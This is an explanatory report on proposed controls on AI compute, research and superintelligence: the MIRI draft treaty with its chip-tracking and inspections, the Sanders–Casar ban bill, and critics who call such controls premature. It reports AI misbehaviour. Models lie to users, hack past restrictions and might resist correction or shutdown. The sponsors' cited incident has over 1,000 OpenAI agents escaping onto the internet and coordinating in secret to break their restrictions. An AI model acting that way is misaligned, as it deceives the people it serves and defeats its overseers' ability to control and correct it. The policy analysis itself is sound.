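# Controls on computing power, algorithms and general-purpose AI research to prevent superintelligence, and the case that they are premature

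## What would be controlled, and what "premature" means

Controls on AI development are rules about how companies and researchers build AI systems, rather than how people use them. Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have called for such controls to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Their proposals cover general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, and range from a duty to report large projects to a worldwide ban. Some would cap the computing power used to build a system, and some would also restrict research on better methods.

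Critics often call these controls premature. They may mean that nobody has yet shown the danger, that the drawbacks are too great, that the rules would not work, or that lawmakers should deal with other harms first. A critic can hold just one of these objections and apply it to only some kinds of control. Distinguishing these positions takes some knowledge of how developers build AI.

### Compute, algorithms and data

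*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI, which skilled people supply and combine. Data is the text, images and other material that a system learns from. Algorithms are the methods, including the system's design and learning procedure. Compute is computing power and, by extension, the chips that provide it.

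An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training uses data to adjust these parameters so that the model's outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but the answers add up. Researchers at Epoch AI, who track the industry, estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference for about a billion users. They had earlier estimated that most of the company's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore directly restrict only part of a company's chip use.

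Improvements in algorithms, called algorithmic progress, can also substitute for more compute. The usual example is the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, which let developers get much more capability from the same data and chips. Limiting compute alone would leave this route open, so the strictest proposals also restrict research.

### How to measure a training run

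The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the total number of operations in the whole run, so it resembles the distance a car has travelled and not its speed. For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate. It appears in the European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to guidelines from the EU's executive body:

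C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The six comes from the steps of training. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. One of the Commission's examples is a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

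6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The same number can be converted into chip time. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip capable of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, the small model needs about 400 chip-weeks. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they run at half their top speed, 100 of them can finish the job in about eight weeks.

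Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, take far more computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six thousand times the small model's total. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about seventeen months, so a legal threshold that no company exceeds when legislators set it can soon be exceeded by several.

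There is less agreement on which computation to count than on how to calculate it. For models that may pose the gravest risks, the Commission includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of private synthetic data, leaves out failed experiments, and accepts an error of 30 percent. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times, though they note that such later enhancements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. When models differ in compute by powers of ten, a 30 percent error hardly matters, but a twentyfold difference does.

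### Why regulators turn to compute

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs. One is that it is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw enormous amounts of power. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle. It has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 processors, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion.

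Compute is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two users cannot have the same processing time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable too. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas no comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

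The last property is that few companies make the chips. Sastry and colleagues, citing figures from 2020 to 2023, report that Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and that Nvidia held more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

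These properties make it possible to regulate chips, but regulating chips gives only partial control over AI. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its machines are computing. To learn that, a regulator needs reports from the owner or access to the site, either of which somewhat reduces privacy and commercial secrecy. The size of a training run is also only a proxy for what a model can do, and a cruder one for the harm it might cause, as Heim and Koessler concede, though they defend its use.

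### Superintelligence and the fear of losing control

Superintelligence has no settled legal definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US in September 2026 uses a broader definition. It covers AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The second criterion is based on danger rather than intelligence, so it could apply to a system that is worse than people at many things.

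Much of the worry about timing comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then continues the research. Human researchers take years to train and need sleep. A company cannot quickly hire ten times as many good ones, but it can run more copies of a model if it has the chips. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years of starting. If so, governments would have very little time to react.

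The argument that more capable AI would escape control, rather than simply be a better tool, begins with how models are made. Engineers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and training sets billions or trillions of parameters whose workings nobody can read in any detail. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can therefore give a model a chosen goal, or be sure how it will act in situations unlike its training. Meanwhile, models are getting better at tasks that require pursuing a goal over many steps, and developers have not managed to stop them from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their assignments. A system far more capable than its developers, with a goal that conflicted with theirs, would have a reason to stop them from correcting it, and might be able to. Developers ordinarily make products safe by watching them fail and repairing them, but the first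 serious failure of such a system might leave nobody able to repair it. Critics dispute several of these steps, especially the inference from present misbehaviour to future takeover.

### A ladder of controls

The proposals can be roughly ordered by strictness, from requiring a developer to tell the government what it is doing to banning the work altogether.

| Control | What it requires | Example |
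|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The developer notifies the government of a large training run | US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, above 10²⁶ operations (Heim and Koessler) |
| Testing | The developer looks for dangerous abilities and reduces the risks it finds | The EU's AI Act, above 10²⁵ FLOP (Heim and Koessler) |
| Licensing | The developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model | A draft international agreement, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) |
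| Compute cap | Nobody may train a model above a set size | The same draft, above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Research restriction | Nobody may pursue certain methods for making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | The same draft, for research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat inspection |
| Ban | Nobody may build superintelligence | The Sanders–Casar bill (Roll Call) |

A compute threshold and a compute cap are both amounts of training compute, and people often confuse them. A developer may cross a threshold but then takes on a duty, such as reporting or testing, whereas crossing a cap is forbidden.

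How restrictive a control is depends on its details as well as its place on the ladder. A ban that applied only to superintelligence in the strict sense would not affect any product now on sale. The draft agreement's cap, lower on the ladder, falls below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale. The Sanders–Casar bill combines controls from several rungs. Besides the ban, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had issued safety rules, require the department's approval before public release, and outlaw systems with "precursor" traits such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

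"Premature" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which level of control it refers to. Heim and Koessler support reporting and testing above a threshold now, but oppose using training compute alone to determine which safeguards a developer must finally adopt. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but declined to endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach". He does not oppose controls in general. Roll Call also notes that three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal on AI between the US and China.

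### Four objections under one word

In its narrow sense, "premature" means that a control might be right one day but present evidence or tools do not support it. Reason magazine objects to the Sanders–Casar bill partly on this ground, complaining in the headline of *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would do so because of what tomorrow's AI might do. Less obviously, a control can be premature because using it too soon would give up leverage. Sastry and colleagues report that when the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, some critics thought it wiser to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers than to give it a reason to build its own industry. Anyone who objects to a control's timing should be able to say what conditions would justify it.

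A control is disproportionate if it does more harm than it is expected to prevent. Someone can think a control is disproportionate and still accept that the danger is real. Scher and colleagues list serious drawbacks of their own proposal, including the loss of beneficial AI, a burden on industry and financial markets, an end to the American lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand will weigh the drawbacks differently, and better inspection technology will not settle that disagreement.

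Others doubt that the controls would work. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, small specialised models can have dangerous abilities, and companies or states can evade the rules. Waiting would not solve these problems and may make them worse. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would suffice if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it later. This objection is therefore in tension with the complaint that controls are premature, because by the time a government has better evidence, its controls may no longer work.

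The last objection is that lawmakers who worry about superintelligence neglect people whom AI is harming now, through surveillance, discrimination or the loss of work. People who object on these grounds may want more regulation than advocates of a compute cap do, but of a different kind. "Premature" is a poor description of their position, because they would not necessarily support the same controls ten years later.

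Some advocates of a halt also use the word "premature". Scher and colleagues apply it in their title to superintelligence itself, which they say developers must not create until they know how to do so safely. The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof. Those who want regulation must first show the danger if regulation is what's premature, whereas calling superintelligence premature means that those who want to build it must first show that it is safe.

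### From the pause letter to the bills of 2026

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- **October 2023.** President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduces reporting above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revokes the order in January 2025.
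- **August 2024.** The EU's AI Act enters into force. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models begin a year later.
- **Autumn 2025.** The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support. It has since drawn about 134,000 signatures.
- **November 2025.** Scher and colleagues publish their draft international agreement.
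- **8 September 2026.** The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduces a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers ask the prime minister to back it, and the government declines, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the text as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.
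- **23 September 2026.** Sanders and Casar unveil their bill in Washington.

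## The case for an international halt: caps on training and tracked chips

The most restrictive proposals would stop the training of more capable general-purpose AI everywhere and track chips to verify that it had stopped. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, sets out such a halt in fifteen articles and a long commentary. The United States and China would lead the halt, and other countries would join. Companies could not train more capable models until researchers had learned how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

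### Why stop altogether

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence (to make it reliably pursue what people intend), and researchers are unlikely to find out before a company builds one.
2. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, and even a 10 percent chance of that is intolerable.
3. The danger is the same whoever builds it, so one company or state that carries on can undo everyone else's restraint.
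4. Rival states will not stop on the strength of each other's word.

If all four hold, the halt has to cover the whole world, and governments need a way to check on one another.

In support of the first premise, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that remain unsolved. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but users still find wordings that get around the refusals. This shows that the methods are immature, not that they will stay so, and Scher and colleagues say they do not try to prove the premise in full. Unlike most people who want AI regulated, they conclude from the premise that a licence from a regulator would mean little, because no inspector could tell a safe design from a dangerous one.

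The 10 percent figure is a matter of expert opinion. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The argument could hold even if the chance were much lower, because it compares AI with the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly.

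On the third premise, they estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 parties, and people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built the bomb. A superintelligence treaty would have to prevent every such exception.

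Some researchers hope that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues say this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now. But they worry that an AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem. A stronger one would have to be trustworthy already, or under secure control, before anyone could rely on its answers. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But because nobody knows how hard the problem is, they want an agreement that can last longer and that governments could still end early.

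### Which training runs could go ahead

Developers could freely train models using less than 10²² FLOP, while training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For runs between those limits, a developer would first have to hand over its code, open its training data to supervised inspection and estimate the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

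The draft treaty allows at most 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can stop developers from greatly improving them.

The cap is low compared with existing models. Even the European Commission's example of a small model, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, would have needed both inspectors' approval. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five hundred times the cap.

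Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the frontier. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They also want a margin for algorithmic progress. Arms control offers precedents for limits below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the US and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The technical body could allow training runs above the cap for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, if neither the US nor China objected.

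### How long sixteen chips would take

Outsiders cannot count the operations in a training run, so the agreement would control the machines that perform them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspectors. The limit depends partly on how much training someone could do unobserved.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Suppose that a hidden cluster of 16 achieves 40 percent of its top speed:

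16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

The owner would need less than three weeks to pass the threshold for supervision, but reaching the cap would take about as long as the chips' useful life. Scher and colleagues assume the owner is more efficient, running the chips at 50 percent of top speed and using 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle twice as fast. They estimate about a week to pass the threshold and two years to reach the cap. The agreement counts 8-bit operations in full, so using them saves time but doesn't reduce the FLOP counted. On either assumption, the owner could easily break the lower limit with undeclared chips, but breaking the upper one would be impractical.

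Larger clusters get there much sooner, and the authors' timetable for finding them follows the same arithmetic:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When monitoring should begin |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, monitoring begins at about the time the owner could first complete a forbidden training run. The treaty text is stricter, giving states 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit. Its drafters evidently expect some of the small ones to turn up late.

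### Finding the chips and watching them

A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Electricity explains much of the difference. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts and the transmission lines to carry it. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. To find small clusters, governments would rely on sales records, informers and sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the sales records will have gaps.

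Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries in the agreement could normally buy chips from one another, but export controls would cut off other countries, which would give them a reason to join.

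At the monitored sites, inspectors would have to distinguish large-scale training from inference, which would stay legal. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. Connecting them with slow cables would therefore prevent a data centre from training a large model but let it keep answering users' questions. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

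The proposed halt assumes that running an existing model is harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time could not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Once a model can do AI research well, running it speeds up the work the halt is meant to stop, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use it. Scher and colleagues expect that to be much harder and perhaps impossible. Because the agreement would let people keep whatever models existed when it began, the assumption needs rechecking with each new generation.

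### Catching and stopping a cheat

The US and China would each most fear a secret project run by the other. The draft provides for challenge inspections, which can require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. But the agreement's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the US and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which members promise not to interfere with, and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum. This is a weak point in the relationship that the whole agreement depends on, though negotiators could change the voting rule.

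A government under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. Other members could then impose trade restrictions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the remaining members would promise not to retaliate. Members could leave after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling their large clusters, but they would then face the same measures, as would countries that never joined.

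Scher and colleagues spell out the military option because they think deterrence depends on it. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran was much weaker than the states that attacked it, so the strikes offer little guidance on how anyone would stop China or the US. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and endured sanctions to get nuclear weapons.

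The halt has no end date. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had spent years solving the problems in their field and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The authors would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under international monitoring, but they leave the details open. Changes to the agreement need the consent of both founding members, so either could prolong the halt by refusing.

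### Other ways to design a halt

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has the same thresholds and much of the same wording. Its commentary describes the thresholds as guesses. It differs mainly in who holds power. A new international agency would answer to a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council would approve inspections by majority vote, so no single country could block one. This would make cheating harder but might also make the great powers less willing to sign.

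*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before either draft did, with regulation starting at 10²¹. The treaty would take effect soon after two countries ratified it. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate inspection rules later, whereas Scher and colleagues try to write those rules in advance. *Taking control* (2023) describes a national route to the same end, in which the US and the UK adopt caps at home and the first to do so drafts a treaty for other countries.

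Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urged governments to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The notes to *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, describe his target as systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. A ban in those terms does not go out of date as training becomes more efficient, but an inspector cannot apply it to a model that does not exist yet. The treaty drafts therefore also need a numerical cap on training, and Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty contained both.

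In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much looser cap on training of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote and about twice the estimate for Grok 4. His count is broader than usual because, when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, he also counts the compute behind the large one. He would also limit a system's running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second, which he roughly equates to about 100,000 H100s. Without a speed limit, an AI that complied with the training cap might still think and act too quickly for people to supervise it.

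Aguirre wants chips to enforce the limits. A chip could require a new licence after each batch of computation, or connect only to chips on an approved list. It could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. He believes current chips have the hardware for a first version of this, and that regulators would then not need access to data or models. Scher and colleagues trust such devices less. They expect states could defeat the security of current chips, and they cite an estimate that better security would take two to five years to develop, so they want on-site inspectors first.

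| Design | Training illegal above | Oversight begins at | Who would control the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | The US and China, each with a veto |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | A council of 15 states, by majority |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | Member states at yearly reviews, later an agency |
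| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, plus a limit on running speed | 10²⁵ FLOP | National governments, later an agency and its members |

Some people who share the fear would slow development rather than stop it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want superintelligence to arrive over "maybe a decade or so" rather than in a single year, so that society has time to prepare. Scher and colleagues agree that time helps, but the agreement they propose would let progress towards superintelligence resume only once researchers knew how to make it safe, however long that took.

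### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would be expensive and could be abused, and that inspections might leak military and commercial secrets. Aguirre thinks that the loss of useful AI would be smaller than it sounds, because many of the best scientific tools are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, far too little to need approval under any of these drafts. Several signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also say that they want specific tools that help to cure diseases, but not general superhuman machines. Aguirre still calls slower medical progress "a real cost". He also concedes that a compute limit, unless it were quite low, would probably not prevent general-purpose AI that could cause severe disruption without being superintelligent, so he proposes strict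 legal liability and licensing as well.

The agreement also relies on AI training continuing to require many chips. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and to less than a single H100 after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the computing power of most home PC hardware, so within a few more years the limit would have to cover ordinary computers. The draft restricts research to prevent this, but a new approach that needed few chips could still defeat the agreement. Methods that improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers could do the same, and Scher and colleagues already saw early signs of that in OpenAI's reasoning models.

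Political will was lacking too. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with easier steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, then a hotline, advance notice of large training runs and trial inspections. MIRI replies to the sceptics that many policies lack political will until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. That is a fair point about history, but it does not show that the will would come while the chips could still be traced. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, but such calls do not commit any government to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions,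 given the urgency.

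## Bills to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI

An international halt would still need national laws that bind companies. Legislators in the US and the UK proposed several in 2026, but none has passed. The hardest part of writing these laws is defining what they forbid. A bill can ban superintelligence that people cannot control, or capabilities that might lead to it, such as doing AI research without human help. It can also restrict inputs, such as training compute or data centres. Officials can measure inputs early and fairly easily, but many systems that use a lot of compute are harmless. A ban on uncontrollable superintelligence would not affect those systems, but officials may be unable to apply it until a dangerous system exists.

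The Sanders–Casar bill, formally the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act or S.5493, combines all three approaches.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or at most cognitive tasks, or any AI that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power.

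The sponsors began with broader wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition covered a product that had just gone on sale. The later wording would cover Astra only if it beat people in most domains.

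A court would still need to know which domains count and which humans to compare the system with. A model might outperform the average adult in most school subjects but do worse than experienced professionals in most occupations.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics. Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and that a company would break the law even if it used such a system only internally.

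Finally, the bill would immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU's testing requirements start at the same threshold, and training Grok 4 took about fifty times as many operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take months or many years, depending on how quickly the president and Congress filled and funded the department. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

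The department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Testing the traits on Astra

Press reports identify five of the six traits. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, suggests the sixth by listing subverting shutdown commands among the abilities the sponsors want to ban. It also describes the incidents that prompted the bill. Those incidents, together with what developers know about models of Astra's generation, allow a rough test.

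| Trait | Evidence from current models | Would the bill cover Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | The sponsors state that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI | Yes, on the sponsors' account |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their AI broke into other companies' systems | Very probably |
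| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Researchers have used AI to create new viruses | Depends on whom it helps, and how much |
| Deceiving humans | Models sometimes lie to users, and can write a convincing fraudulent letter on request | Yes |
| Modifying its own functions | A model's parameters normally stay fixed in use, but an AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools | Depends on what "functions" means |
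| Subverting shutdown commands | OpenAI's agents broke restrictions, which is not the same as resisting shutdown | Unclear |

The bill bans any system with even one of these traits, so Astra would almost certainly be illegal. This is mainly because the bill covers the capacity to do these things, whether or not the system ever does them. Developers can train a model to refuse to hack, but it keeps the skill. That skill also has good uses, since engineers must find a security flaw before they can repair it.

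The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities might let a company keep its model once they are removed. For some capabilities, removal may be feasible. But much of AI research is ordinary programming and data analysis, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove a model's ability to do it without ruining the model for other software work.

### Does the bill outlaw AI already in use?

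Del Schlangen argues in Reason that it does, citing the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the bill's list. He acknowledges that people could dispute whether AI now "greatly" accelerates research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI use within research accounted for most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. But the trait also covers systems that "automate" research, and the bill does not require them to do so greatly.

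This reading is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurances. Roll Call reports that he told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A narrow medical tool could stay legal. But if every leading general-purpose model has a forbidden trait, those models are banned for good, and a temporary pause followed by charters would do little for them. The sponsors could narrow the ban by specifying a test and a score for each trait. Developers would then have a reason to make their models score low on the tests, and officials would have to keep replacing the tests as models improved.

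Schlangen also objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because governments already forbid people to keep nerve gas or plutonium at home, whatever they intend to do with it. Schlangen would have to argue that AI is less dangerous than those materials, or much more useful.

His other complaint is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers cannot fully predict a model's abilities before they train it, so few would intend to create a forbidden trait, and prosecutors who had to prove intent would rarely win. But any developer that trained a successor to a model like Astra would know that it was likely to have several of the traits, and so could be found reckless. The ban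 on capabilities would then work much like a ban on training frontier models.

The word "possess" could extend the law well beyond AI companies. Anyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) might have an illegal system on a private computer.

### The sponsors' reasons for acting early

Sanders and Casar argue that companies are already failing to control systems weaker than superintelligence and should not build stronger ones. In their main example, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A ban that began only when a system could overpower people would depend on its developer noticing in time, and in this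 case the developer was slow to notice what much less capable systems were doing.

The sponsors also want to hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI promised in 2025 to stop development if their technology outpaced their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors think the companies have done nothing meaningful to keep these promises. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments, which each company bases on its own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that multiple employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

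These reasons support outside supervision and perhaps a pause, but they give less support to a permanent ban on every system with a precursor trait, because better security and faster detection might have prevented the incident at OpenAI. To justify the ban, the sponsors would need to show that companies cannot control such systems even with much better safeguards.

### Marcus's objection to a permanent ban

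Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, agrees with much of the sponsors' diagnosis. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on the day of the announcement, Marcus (2026) wrote that there was "a lot to like" in the proposal but that it clearly went too far. He accepts that the US may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He also wants an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023. He opposes a "permanent, unilateral ban" and would prefer to require developers to demonstrate safety first.

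He was responding to the announcement, before the sponsors published the bill's text. He reproduced a social media post claiming that the bill would pause all AI development in the United States. The pause in the published bill covered only systems above 10²⁵ operations, and the definition of superintelligence no longer included systems that merely match people.

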